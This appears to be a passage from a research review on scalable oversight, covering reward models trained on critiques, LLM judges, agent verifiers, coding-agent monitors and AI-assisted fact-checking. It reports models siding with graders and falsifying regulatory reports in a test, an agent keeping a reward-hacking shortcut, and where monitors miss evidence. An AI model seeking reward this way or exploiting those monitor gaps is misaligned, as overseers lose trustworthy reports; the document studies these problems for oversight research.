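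The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, reports a similar pattern in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports. On neutral questions about programming style, later versions also sided more with the grader on average, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. The method is limited because the beliefs were artificial and the invented documents may have affected the models in other ways.

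These experiments suggest a risk for chains of assistants, though they didn't test one. An assistant that follows its grader may return whichever verdict it expects the next level to reward. If the next level can check the evidence behind the verdict, a false report at least risks a low score.

### Training on reasons as well as labels

Some recent reward models write a critique of two responses before choosing between them. Developers usually train them by rewarding the right choice, which recreates the yes-or-no problem inside the reward model. With only two options, a model can choose correctly after a bad critique, and training then reinforces the bad critique along with the choice, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH*.

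Their remedy uses 12,000 comparisons with critiques written by people and 48,000 with only a label. A helper model learns from the human critiques to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. A second helper marks each point as covered, missing or misstated. If m points are covered, u are missing and e are misstated, the critique's score is:

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that covers three points, misses one and misstates one scores 6/9, or about 0.67. The reward model receives this score as a bonus only when it also makes the right choice. After training, the model works without the helpers.

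Li and colleagues tested the method on two base models and seven benchmarks, and it outperformed training on labels alone in every test. Part of the gain may come from a larger model they used to turn the human critiques into lists of points. The benchmarks mainly measure whether the reward model makes the right choice, so they don't show whether a person could do more with its critiques.

In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasons help when training agents rather than reward models. An expert model reviewed smaller agents' work on customer-service and online-shopping tasks, and for each mistake wrote a critique and a corrected action. In all eight comparisons, agents trained on both succeeded more often than agents trained only on the corrected actions, by an average of 8.4 percentage points. Training on the critiques alone also worked better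 than training on the corrected actions alone.

The expert's critiques were useful largely because it had information the agents lacked, such as reference solutions and success criteria. When Zeng and colleagues withheld this information, the agents' success rate fell by 7.5 points on average. Replacing the expert's detailed instructions with minimal ones usually lowered the rate by less.

None of these studies compares a chain that passes evidence upwards with one that passes only verdicts, but the book experiment could be adapted to do so. Some evaluators would see only lower-level verdicts on whether each part of a summary was accurate, while others could also open the passages behind those verdicts. People who had read the books would judge the results.

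## What automated judges need to be shown

In many of these chains, the next level up is a language model. Replacing a judge that makes mistakes with a more capable one may not help if the judge isn't shown the information it needs. By the data-processing inequality, no judge can extract from an answer information that the answer doesn't contain. But a judge may have learned the relevant facts in training, so it takes an experiment to find out how much worse it judges when a source is missing.

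### A better judge or a better view

Kumar and colleagues ran such experiments on seven public datasets. They gave a judge the same output twice with the same instructions, once with the material the output was supposed to respect and once without it. Depending on the task, that material was a source article, retrieved passages, a sentence to translate or a set of requirements. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini.

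The cleanest test used 1,100 claims that people had already labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. It scored three judges on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it leaves alone. Guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The worst judge with the document beat the best judge without it by almost 0.19, while switching judges with the same evidence changed the score by only about 0.02.

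A judge's capability mattered more when it could see the source passages, at least on RAGTruth, where judges had to mark the exact words that were wrong. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.185 to 0.217 without the passages and from 0.336 to 0.476 with them. Without the passages, the judges also flagged 73% to 80% of the text in answers that contained no errors.

This is the opposite of the second-floor case, in which the judge missed an error. False alarms were also common with news summaries when the judge couldn't see the article. It caught 93% of the sentences with errors but also flagged 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct sentences and caught slightly fewer errors. A judge looking for errors it can't check apparently tends to report them anyway.

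Showing the judge the source didn't always help. On long-document summaries, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, perhaps because the judge couldn't use so much text. On translations out of English, it made the judge miss more errors. Before scoring, Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 types of error by where the evidence for them lies. On average, the source raised the share of errors found by 21 percentage points when the evidence lay entirely outside the output, and lowered it by 10 points when the evidence lay entirely within it, as with a grammatical mistake.

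The study calls for some caution because its three authors all work for one company, Hosho, and kept their advance predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet confirm when they wrote them. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met the bar they had set and 50 went in the predicted direction. Their theory treats a judge as a kind of control system, and most of the numerical predictions they derived from it failed. The gap on the 1,100 claims is among their firmer results, because it relies on other people's labels and appears in all eleven collections the claims came from. But the study covered only three judges, and a model that had memorised more of the relevant facts might do better without the document.

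### How much material, and which

A judge may need only a small part of the source. On 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues showed the judge only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. The judge found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% with the full source. But false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, so the result did not meet the criterion they had set in advance. When the judge saw everything except those sentences, false alarms nearly tripled.

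The selection rule in this test was neutral because it depended only on closeness to the claim, but a supplier with a stake in the verdict could pick a different 11%.

Numbering the source sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint also reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, but the share of errors the judge found fell by half a percentage point.

Material that only looks relevant can do harm. In one test, when the judge received the passages for a different question, it raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 when it had no passages and 7.5 when it had the right ones. It found more of the real errors than it did with no passages, but probably only because it flagged more text.

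A subtler problem is that adding a correct reference answer, which many developers already have, can make the judge less accurate even when it is also given the source. On the news summaries, adding a human-written summary cut the judge's balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618 and raised the share of correct sentences it flagged from 31% to 70%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that comparing two summaries is easier than searching an article, so the judge relied on the reference and treated anything missing from it as unsupported. On questions with a single right answer, the judge did better with the reference than with the source (0.919 against 0.852). A reference is one conclusion drawn from the source, so it can replace the source only when no other conclusion is acceptable.

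### When a system acts on the judge's report

Many developers also give a judge's report to the model that wrote the output so that it can revise its work. If the report is mistaken, the model can damage work that was already correct, as in Tanveer's experiment.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on 1,080 responses to prompts with constraints that a program can verify, such as a length limit or a required format. After one round of revision, the program checked the responses again. They repeated the test with factual questions and arithmetic problems:

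| Feedback to the model | Constraints met | Questions right | Arithmetic right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Report from a judge without the material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Report from a judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only "revise" | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Report from the scoring program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

In the first column, the judge without the material saw the response but none of the requirements. Revisions based on its reports fixed 90 constraints and broke 331. An instruction to revise, with no report, fixed 98 and broke 56, so the judge's reports were worse than none. Of the 331 broken constraints, the judge had wrongly reported 185 as violated, and the rest were side effects of other edits. Over three rounds on a subset of 300 responses, the share of constraints met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

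Most real judges would see at least part of the task. In a more realistic test on the same 300 responses, the judge saw the user's request but not the constraints, as if a developer had put them in separate standing instructions. Acting on the judge's reports still lowered the share of constraints met by 8 percentage points, and two repeat runs gave almost the same result.

Showing a judge the material wasn't enough to make its feedback safe either. Most of the complaints about arithmetic from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge in the table, were wrong even when it could see the problem. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge and had the material, its reports raised the three scores by about 7, 16 and 6 points.

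For the factual questions and the arithmetic, the scoring program reported only that an answer was wrong. Its reports were never mistaken, but they raised the scores by just 4 and 3 points, less than Haiku's sometimes mistaken explanations did. Explaining an error therefore seems to help a model fix it more than just flagging it does. But Haiku is also a stronger model than the one doing the revising, and its explanations may have helped simply by revealing the right answer.

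### Judges that look for themselves

The judges discussed so far worked only with what the experimenter gave them. When an agent has changed files or written software, the decisive evidence may appear only when someone opens a file or runs a program, so several teams have given judges the tools to do that.

The Agent-as-a-Verifier system of Sun and colleagues divides the work among six model roles:

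1. An extractor turns the record of the agent's run into a set of linked claims, ending with the claim about what the agent delivered. It does this before any checks run, so the results can't influence which claims it writes down.
2. A compiler lists the checks that each claim has to pass. For the final claim, it sees only the task and basic information about the starting files. The agent therefore can't substitute an easier goal, such as passing the tests that came with the task.
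3. A critic tries to think of a case in which every check would pass but the claim would be false, or in which the claim would be true but a check would fail. If it finds one, the compiler revises the list.
4. For each check, one model proposes a procedure, another runs it, and a third reviews whether the result settles the question.
5. Ordinary code combines the results into an overall verdict, ranging from "verified" to "refuted". A check that crashes never counts in the agent's favour, and a log entry can't settle a question about what is in the final files.

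The result is a certificate containing the claims, the checks, the saved evidence and the verdict. It isn't a proof, because models chose the claims and checks and reviewed the evidence. But someone who doubts the verdict can see which check it depends on and run that check again.

Sun and colleagues tested the system on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The verifier had to pick the best of five recorded runs for each of 89 tasks. The choice mattered for only 36 tasks, because in the others all five runs had passed or all had failed. The verifier picked a passing run for 30 of the 36, compared with 24 when the same model scored the recorded runs. The best published version of the scoring method, which uses a different model, picked a passing run for about 28.

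The comparison favours the verifier in some ways. When several runs tied for its top rank, the verifier got credit if any of them had passed. It could inspect files and run programs, while the scoring method only read the record. It also took tens of minutes per run, whereas the scoring method took seconds per comparison. The result therefore supports looking at the finished work more strongly than it supports reporting evidence instead of a score.

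In one run, the verifier found an error that the benchmark's tests had missed. The agent had to write a fast program for finding a matrix's dominant eigenvector, a vector that the matrix stretches without turning. It used a shortcut for two-by-two matrices and passed the tests, which checked only one random matrix of each size. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices, found one on which the shortcut gave a wrong answer, and saved it as a counterexample. Sun and colleagues describe the agent's program as reward hacking, meaning that it earned the reward without doing the task properly. It looks more like a rounding bug, since the counterexample mixes entries around 10^23 with entries smaller than 1. Still, the agent kept the shortcut even after its own stress test had reported a failure of this kind.

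The verifier's six misses had three causes. In two tasks, it verified a failing run because it had checked the agent's work against files the agent had produced. The judge in the circle problem made a similar mistake when it took its expected outputs from the proposer's formula. In two other tasks, the verifier rejected the only passing run because it read the task too literally. In one of these, the program had loaded a standard software module that the task didn't mention. In the last two, the verifier couldn't run the decisive checks. When the researchers reran selected tasks with a stronger model in every role, the verifier corrected some errors but repeated some of the first two kinds.

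The verifier can also report to an agent while it works. With the verifier's help, an agent solved 11 of 12 difficult mathematics problems instead of 8, 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 63, and 45 of 50 security tasks instead of 37. On one mathematics problem, the agent's first answer was wrong by less than a million-billionth, too little for a numerical check to detect, but the verifier refuted it by analysis. Runs with the verifier took about ten times as long, and each agent attempted each task only once. The study also had no control group of agents that were simply told to try again, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the evidence.

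#### Probing what the screenshots missed

Agents that operate a computer through its screen pose a similar problem. The usual record of their work is a series of screenshots, which may not show whether a setting changed or what a saved file contains. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, trained a judge to request the missing evidence. It reads the task, the agent's actions and the latest screenshots, then lists the conditions for success and marks each one as satisfied, violated or unresolved. If it can't reach a verdict, it sends the unresolved conditions to a second model, the probe. The probe inspects the computer in the state the agent left it and reports back. The judge can use the probe at most twice.

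In one case, the agent had to turn off a feature called Presenter Console, and no screenshot showed the setting. The trained judge told the probe to look under Tools and then Options, and the probe found the setting in two steps. When a request named the setting but not its location, the probe took nine steps and never found it.

On 414 desktop runs, the trained judge's verdicts matched an automatic test of the outcome 74% of the time without probing and 82% with up to two rounds of probing. Some of this gap may come from cases where the judge returned no verdict without more evidence.

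Wang and colleagues argue that knowing what to check matters more than the size of the judge. Without special training, judges ranging from a model with 4 billion parameters to GPT-5.4 averaged 68% to 70% accuracy across desktop, mobile and web tasks. A trained 4-billion-parameter judge averaged 74%. But size made a large difference on desktop tasks, where the untrained GPT-5.4 scored 82%, about the same as the trained judge, and the untrained small model scored 74%. On mobile tasks, GPT-5.4 did worse than the untrained small model. Even the trained judge was right only 63% of the time on web tasks.

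#### Checking the log against the result

A judge can detect some faults only by comparing two sources. In an example from *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), an assistant's spending report gives an Amazon total of $1,147, but the log of the account data it retrieved shows $1,832.48.

Sauron, an automated judge, queries both the log and the final files. A separate component checks each claim against its source before the claim can support a verdict. To test Sauron, the researchers planted 13 kinds of fault in copies of assistants' runs and paired each of the 637 faulty copies with a clean one. Sauron flagged 97% of the faulty copies and 2% of the clean ones, a difference of 95 points. Without the log, two rival judges either barely distinguished the two groups or flagged the clean copies more often. With the full log, their differences were 67 and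 71 points.

So access to the log accounted for most but not all of the gap. A test that removed parts of Sauron also suggests this. The full system had an F1 of 0.96, which fell by 0.15 without the log and by 0.03 without the step that checks claims against their sources. The team, most of whom work at Scale AI, built both the system and the planted faults, so an independent test would be useful.

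### Errors that evidence doesn't prevent

A judge without relevant evidence should decline to give a verdict, and the judges in a recent fact-checking experiment usually did. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had assessed. In the main condition, each claim came with the relevant evidence mixed with passages about other claims. In a second condition, the judges got only the unrelated passages and could answer that there wasn't enough information, but they still gave verdicts on 7% to 14% of the claims.

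These weren't all mistakes, because a passage might have been relevant by chance or a model might have remembered the facts. But an overseer who received such a verdict couldn't tell that none of the supplied evidence was meant to support it. In two of the four procedures in this condition, models had to quote their evidence, software checked the quotations, and another model assessed what each one established. Even these procedures, which were more elaborate than a single judge, issued some verdicts without the relevant evidence.

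When shown the evidence, a larger judge did worse than a smaller one. A model with 9 billion parameters was right on 186 of the 300 claims, and one with 27 billion from the same family was right on 156. The larger model answered "not enough information" 151 times, compared with 93 for the smaller one. When it did rule for or against a claim, it was right slightly more often (81% compared with 75%). Pavlíček and colleagues chose a sample in which most claims had a definite answer, so the larger model's caution lost it more correct answers than it gained.

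Judges also overlook the significance of evidence they have read. *Cherry-pick Override* examined 150 claims whose evidence, according to the dataset's annotators, pointed both ways. The judges could answer "conflicting". Their instructions gave three examples of such cases and told them not to pick a side. A panel of three judges picked a side anyway on 18.7% of the claims, and four newer judges working alone did so on 21.3% to 48.0%. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted it for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wore N-95 masks for long periods. The panel rejected the claim with an average confidence of 96%.

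The judges could often recognise the conflict when asked about it directly. In a fresh conversation, two of them identified it in about two thirds of the cases where they had picked a side. Making a judge list the evidence on each side before ruling reduced the problem, but judges often listed the counterevidence and then ruled against it. Part of the reduction was spurious, because judges also started to call one-sided evidence conflicting. All these rates depend on the dataset's labels, and nobody has independently confirmed the labels for conflicting evidence.

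Similar failures occur when models monitor agents. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun et al.) describes three tests with 100 cases each. The first deleted requirements from a software specification, and the monitor had to find the choices in the code that the specification no longer covered. The second made five changes to each program that broke its documented behaviour but still passed the existing tests. The third used real coding sessions that ended just before the user objected to something, and the monitor had to identify the decision that the user should have checked.

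The researchers traced the failures of three monitors to their earliest cause. In the first two tests, the monitor had the relevant evidence in view in 69% to 81% of its failures. In the rest, it hadn't opened the right file or the relevant part hadn't appeared. In the third test, the evidence was in view in every failure, which is less surprising because the monitor worked from a session history and didn't have to choose which files to open. The analysis of the second test covers only failures to locate a change, not failures to understand it.

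Monitors can also miss evidence that they are shown. The sessions in the third test averaged about 54,000 tokens. When the same three monitors read the original records, they pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions but only 42% of the longest third. Software that grouped the records by activity and kept links to the originals raised the figure for the longest sessions by 11 percentage points. Some of these failures were therefore probably due to how the evidence was presented, and a more capable model may not be the only way to reduce them.

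## Fact-checking with an AI assistant

People can misread evidence or trust a verdict too much. Fact-checking is a good task for measuring both errors, because researchers can use claims they already know to be true or false and vary what an AI assistant shows the person checking them.

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most direct comparison of this sort. Their participants judged whether individual sentences from a chatbot's answers were accurate.

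### One assistant, ten groups

The 1,918 sentences came from real conversations with Google's Gemini chatbot, then called Bard, in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters had labelled each sentence, and the majority label counted as correct.

The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained on fact-checks written by people. It worked in five steps:

1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
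2. It searched the web for material that supported or contradicted each claim.
3. It picked out the most relevant quotations, word for word, with links to the pages.
4. It explained whether each claim was accurate, citing the quotations.
5. It rated the whole sentence as accurate or inaccurate.

Every report had the same parts, so the researchers could show people some of them and hide the rest.

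The assistant was right on 87.7% of all the sentences, and people working without it averaged 75.1%. But its confidence in its own rating was 62% or lower for 280 sentences. It was right on only 60.5% of these, and people did better. The main comparison uses these 280 sentences, which a developer would have most reason to pass to a person.

Each of the ten groups had about 72 people. One group worked unaided, a second saw only the assistant's search results, and a third saw those results and the selected quotations. A fourth read a simple debate, which consisted of two full reports arguing for opposite ratings. The other six saw more of the assistant's conclusions. Everyone who had the assistant got warnings that it could be wrong.

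All ten groups could search the web themselves, so even the unaided group could find evidence, and people who saw only a judgement could check it. The groups differed in how much of the assistant's work they could see.

People judged the 280 sentences correctly 67.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time with the search results and quotations (p = 0.023). (One chart's caption gives the unaided figure as 69.3%, but the statistical analysis uses 67.3%, which also fits the more detailed results.) None of the other eight forms of help produced a significant gain. People given only the search results scored 68.7%, so the selection of quotations seems to have mattered. The debate group scored 64.9%, which was not significantly lower than the unaided group.

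Jain and colleagues compared the quotations group directly with the others and found that it did significantly better than only two: the debate group (p = 0.003) and the group that saw a judgement with a confidence score (p = 0.043). It was not significantly better than the group that saw just the judgement or the groups that saw the judgement with all the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that evidence beat every kind of verdict. The gain over unaided work is also less secure than it looks, because a strict correction for comparing nine forms of help with the unaided group would require a p-value below about 0.006.

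### What happened when the assistant was wrong

Overall accuracy can hide the harm an assistant does. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given before the team had results to share, Bridgers (2024) described a pattern to look for, in which people do better with help on average but worse than they would have done alone whenever the AI is mistaken.

The differences are much clearer when the 280 sentences are split by whether the assistant's rating was right. In this table, "better" and "worse" mean a statistically significant difference from the unaided group.

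| What people saw | All 280 sentences | When the assistant was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | Better | Better | No clear change |
| Quotations and reasoning, no judgement | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Judgement only | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
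| Judgement and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and judgement | No clear change | Better | Worse |
| All of these and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse |
| Debate | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

Only the search results and quotations raised people's accuracy overall. With them, people were right 79.3% of the time when the assistant was right, compared with 71.3% unaided. When the assistant was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% unaided, a difference that could easily be chance.

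People who saw the quotations, the reasoning and the judgement did even better when the assistant was right, with 86% accuracy. But their overall accuracy was only 69.8%, which implies about 45% when the assistant was wrong. In those cases they had the same quotations as the evidence group, plus a written argument for the wrong answer, and they did much worse than people with no help. Adding a verdict to evidence can therefore do harm, at least when an explanation comes with it.

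When the AI was wrong, its judgement alone misled people less than its judgement with reasons or a confidence score. The effect of the judgement alone just missed statistical significance, so it may still have done some harm. People may have found a bare label easier to ignore, or been more likely to do their own research after seeing one, but Jain and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

Compared with the quotations alone, the fuller report raised people's accuracy by about 7 points when the assistant was right and lowered it by about 19 when it was wrong. If those rates held for other sentences, the fuller report would be the better choice only with an assistant that was right more than about 74% of the time. The assistant in this test was right 60.5% of the time, because the researchers had chosen sentences it was unsure about. On sentences where the assistant was more confident,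 Jain and colleagues found that some of the other forms of help beat the quotations, but the assistant alone was more accurate than people with any kind of help.

The reason the quotations did no harm is also less certain than the result itself. The researchers counted the assistant as wrong whenever its final rating was wrong, but it may have found good sources and drawn the wrong conclusion from them. If it had found only misleading sources, showing people the quotations might have done as much harm as showing them the judgement.

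The debate group's results look as if people ignored what they were shown. They did no better when the assistant's rating was right and no worse when it was wrong. They had twice as much text to read as any other group, and the team hadn't trained the assistant to argue for both sides. The debate also had no replies in which the assistant could point out what each report had left out. The experiment is therefore a weak test of debate as a method, but its result is a fair warning about simply giving people two long reports.

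### Sending only the doubtful sentences to people

The team got its best results by dividing the work between the assistant and people. They accepted the assistant's rating when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the majority rating of several people.

The assistant was right on about 92% of the 1,638 sentences it kept. On the 280 it passed on, the majority answer from unaided people was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the assistant. Passing these sentences to people raised accuracy over the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%, a significant gain. The method works only if the assistant's confidence score falls when it is likely to be wrong, and if people's accuracy falls less than the assistant's on the same sentences.

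In another round, Jain and colleagues gave 264 people the search results and quotations and had them rate the doubtful sentences. Their majority rating was right 84.5% of the time, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. This was significantly better than the assistant alone and better than the same division of work with unaided people (p = 0.001).

The quotations may not account for all of the last two points. The researchers note that people from earlier rounds could take part again and that many may have improved with practice, whereas the unaided ratings came from the first round. They also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the gain might be smaller on a new set.

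In this arrangement, the developer accepts the assistant's verdict on 85% of the sentences without anyone looking at the evidence, and people use its evidence to rate the other 15%. It is weakest when the assistant is confident but wrong. About 8% of the ratings that nobody checked were wrong, and giving human raters better evidence can't correct these mistakes because the raters never see those sentences.

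### The benefit faded with practice

In a third wave of experiments, unaided people from the same pool averaged 82.7% accuracy on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the doubtful sentences they averaged 74.1%, up from 67.3% in the ten-group experiment.

Sending doubtful sentences to people and the rest to the assistant still helped, but showing people the assistant's search results and quotations now made no significant difference. Combined accuracy was 90.5% when people had this evidence and 90.3% when they worked unaided.

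Showing practised people everything, including the judgement and the confidence score, significantly reduced their accuracy on the doubtful sentences, from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). Without the confidence score, the fall was not significant.

People with practice had probably learned to find the same sources themselves. The assistant's evidence would then be redundant, but its wrong conclusions could still mislead them. An assistant might remain useful for longer if it found material that people couldn't easily find.

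Paying for accuracy had a similar but weaker effect. In a version of the ten-group experiment, people could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus raised unaided people's accuracy on the sentences that the assistant got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1% (p = 0.049). The quotations no longer gave a significant advantage over unaided work, although the scores still differed by 3.5 points. The bonus didn't stop people from over-relying on the assistant's judgement and reasoning.

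People also took longer per sentence with every form of assistance than without it, and longest with search results alone. A developer with a fixed budget would therefore have to compare giving people quotations with paying for extra ratings from unaided people. Jain and colleagues didn't make that comparison.

### Passages or explanations

An earlier experiment gave people either the material an AI had read or the conclusion it had drawn from that material. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) used 200 claims that people had written from Wikipedia to fool fact-checkers. Half were true. A search program found ten paragraphs for each claim, and ChatGPT read them and wrote a short explanation of whether the claim was true.

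The 80 participants worked in five groups of 16. Those who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time. The passages raised this to 73% and the explanation to 74%, which is effectively the same. People needed about two and a half minutes per claim with the passages and one minute with the explanation.

The tie disappears when the claims are divided according to whether ChatGPT was right:

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
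|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| The passages and the explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, people did worse than chance. The most common reasons they gave for their decisions were that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, and that they knew nothing about the subject. The minority who rejected a wrong explanation usually did so because it contradicted itself. One explanation called a claim about Charles Evans Hughes false but then said that he had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, as the claim stated.

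People who saw ChatGPT's explanation were still misled when they had the passages too. When ChatGPT was wrong, people given both were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for those given only the passages. With groups this small the gap could be chance, but it agrees with what happened when Jain and colleagues added reasoning and a judgement to quotations. People given both took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they apparently did read the passages.

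Showing people explanations for both sides reduced over-reliance on ChatGPT, but they also lost much of the benefit of its help when it would have been right. A model that must argue for a false claim may invent support for it. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins. He ranked fifth, but in the explanation supporting the claim, the model wrote that Wikipedia ranked him third. A reader with only the two explanations could not tell which one reported the source correctly.

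Some of the results favour verdicts. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims, so someone who copied its verdict every time would have done better than the average person with the passages, and in far less time. The passages were better only for catching ChatGPT's mistakes. Even when it was wrong, people with the passages barely beat chance, partly because the ten passages the search found included all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of the claims.

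#### Adding links to an answer

Many chatbots add an explanation and links to sources to their answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested these additions separately and together. Their 308 participants each answered eight difficult questions after seeing a response from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each response came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

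When Theta was wrong, people who saw only its answer were right 21.8% of the time. Adding an explanation lowered this to 17.2%, adding links raised it to 31.8%, and adding both raised it to 23.1%. When Theta was right, accuracy rose from 67.2% to 78.2% with an explanation, 73.4% with links and 79.9% with both.

Every response included a verdict, so this experiment can't show whether people would have done better without one. But it does show that explanations led people to agree with Theta more often whether Theta was right or wrong, while links led them to agree more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong.

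The low scores on wrong answers are partly due to the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues picked questions that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a trial, and Theta's wrong answers were often more plausible than the right ones.

An explanation can contain evidence against its own conclusion. When asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at roughly half. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers had inconsistencies like this. People who saw one were right 30.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% for those who saw a consistent explanation. Most people still missed the contradiction or weren't swayed by it.

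### Whether people open the sources

Evidence behind a link can help only people who open it, though the link's presence may have its own effect. Kim and colleagues recorded clicks and found that people opened at least one link in about a quarter of the cases where links were available. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened any, and 45 opened at least one every time.

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link did better than those who had links but didn't open them (37.0% correct versus 24.2%), though most of their answers were still wrong. The people who opened links also spent about twice as long on each question. They chose whether to click, so they may simply have been more careful or more suspicious.

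The links also made people more confident when Theta was wrong, raising average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Some participants said that having sources made an answer more credible. People who don't open the links can therefore treat them as another verdict that the answer has support.

Outside experiments, people seem to check even less. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* draws on the browsing records of 900 American adults who agreed to share them. According to the Pew figures quoted in the blog post *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*, people clicked a link inside an AI-generated summary in 1% of visits to search pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without. This suggests that people seldom read the sources attached to an answer, though many of the searches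 were probably trivial, and a low click rate doesn't show that people accepted anything false.

People read far more when the evidence was on the same screen. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims, each with an AI's verdict, a certainty score and two short documents that opened with a click. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw no explanation.

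In this study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants said they used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information, followed by the explanation (51.8%) and the AI's verdict (41.1%). These self-reports may be inaccurate, but they are consistent with the record of what participants opened.

People seem to have read the explanations instead of some of the documents. Of the people given no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Yet the three groups followed the AI's advice about equally often. Overall, people accepted it 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong.

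The experiment can't show how much the evidence contributed to the low rate of acceptance when the AI was wrong, because every group could open the documents. It was also easy to be cautious, because people could either use the AI's verdict or say that the claim needed more research. Someone who chose more research hadn't necessarily noticed that the AI was wrong.

Warren and colleagues' design differed from Kim and colleagues' in more than how far people had to go to reach the evidence. Warren and colleagues told participants to decide whether to rely on the AI, gave them a five-minute limit, and selected short documents. In early trials, when participants only had to decide whether the claim was true, they often read the evidence and ignored the AI.

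The documents didn't include author or publisher names, so some participants looked for other signs of reliability, and several treated the presence of statistics as one. But statistics are easy to invent, and a reader can't tell whether they are genuine without the source.

### Verdicts on headlines and posts

Fact-checks on social media are usually much shorter than a set of passages. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 2,159 Americans were shown 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some also saw a short assessment of each headline by ChatGPT. The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones they believed.

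ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse with the true ones, calling three true, four false and 13 uncertain. Its assessments didn't help people tell true headlines from false ones. When it called a true headline false, belief in it fell by about 13 percentage points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by about 9 points, perhaps because people took an uncertain answer as a sign that the story might be true.

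Fact-checks written by people raised discernment by 18 points. This result doesn't show that evidence works better than verdicts, because these checks opened by saying whether the claim was true or false. They then commented on the publisher's reputation and added a few supporting details. They were also correct every time, whereas ChatGPT gave a correct verdict on only 21 of the 40 headlines. The researchers gathered the data on human checks about a year later, and they told participants when a check came from ChatGPT but not when it came from a person. The most likely lesson is that accurate verdicts with brief reasons can work well, and that having people read an unreliable checker's opinions can't make it useful.

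People may also discount a verdict they don't like. Participants in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* expected an automated fact-checker to be right about 70% of the time, which was close to experts' estimates, so they could easily dismiss any particular correction as an error. How much they still believed the misinformation afterwards was closely related to their earlier position on the issue. A similar pattern appears with human fact-checkers.

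*Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs, 2024) compared warnings that give reasons with warnings that don't. Participants were 1,810 Americans, who saw 36 posts, some of them misleading. Some participants saw only a flag on the misleading posts, worded "Checked by fact-checkers" or "Checked by other social media users" (*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, 2025). Others saw a community note, in which users of the platform briefly explained why the post was misleading.

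People across the political spectrum trusted the notes more than the flags, and the notes made them better at identifying misleading posts. Drolsbach and colleagues attribute the extra trust mainly to the context the notes supplied, rather than to greater faith in ordinary users as fact-checkers. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) points out that the experiment didn't include notes by professional fact-checkers, so it can't show whose explanations people prefer.

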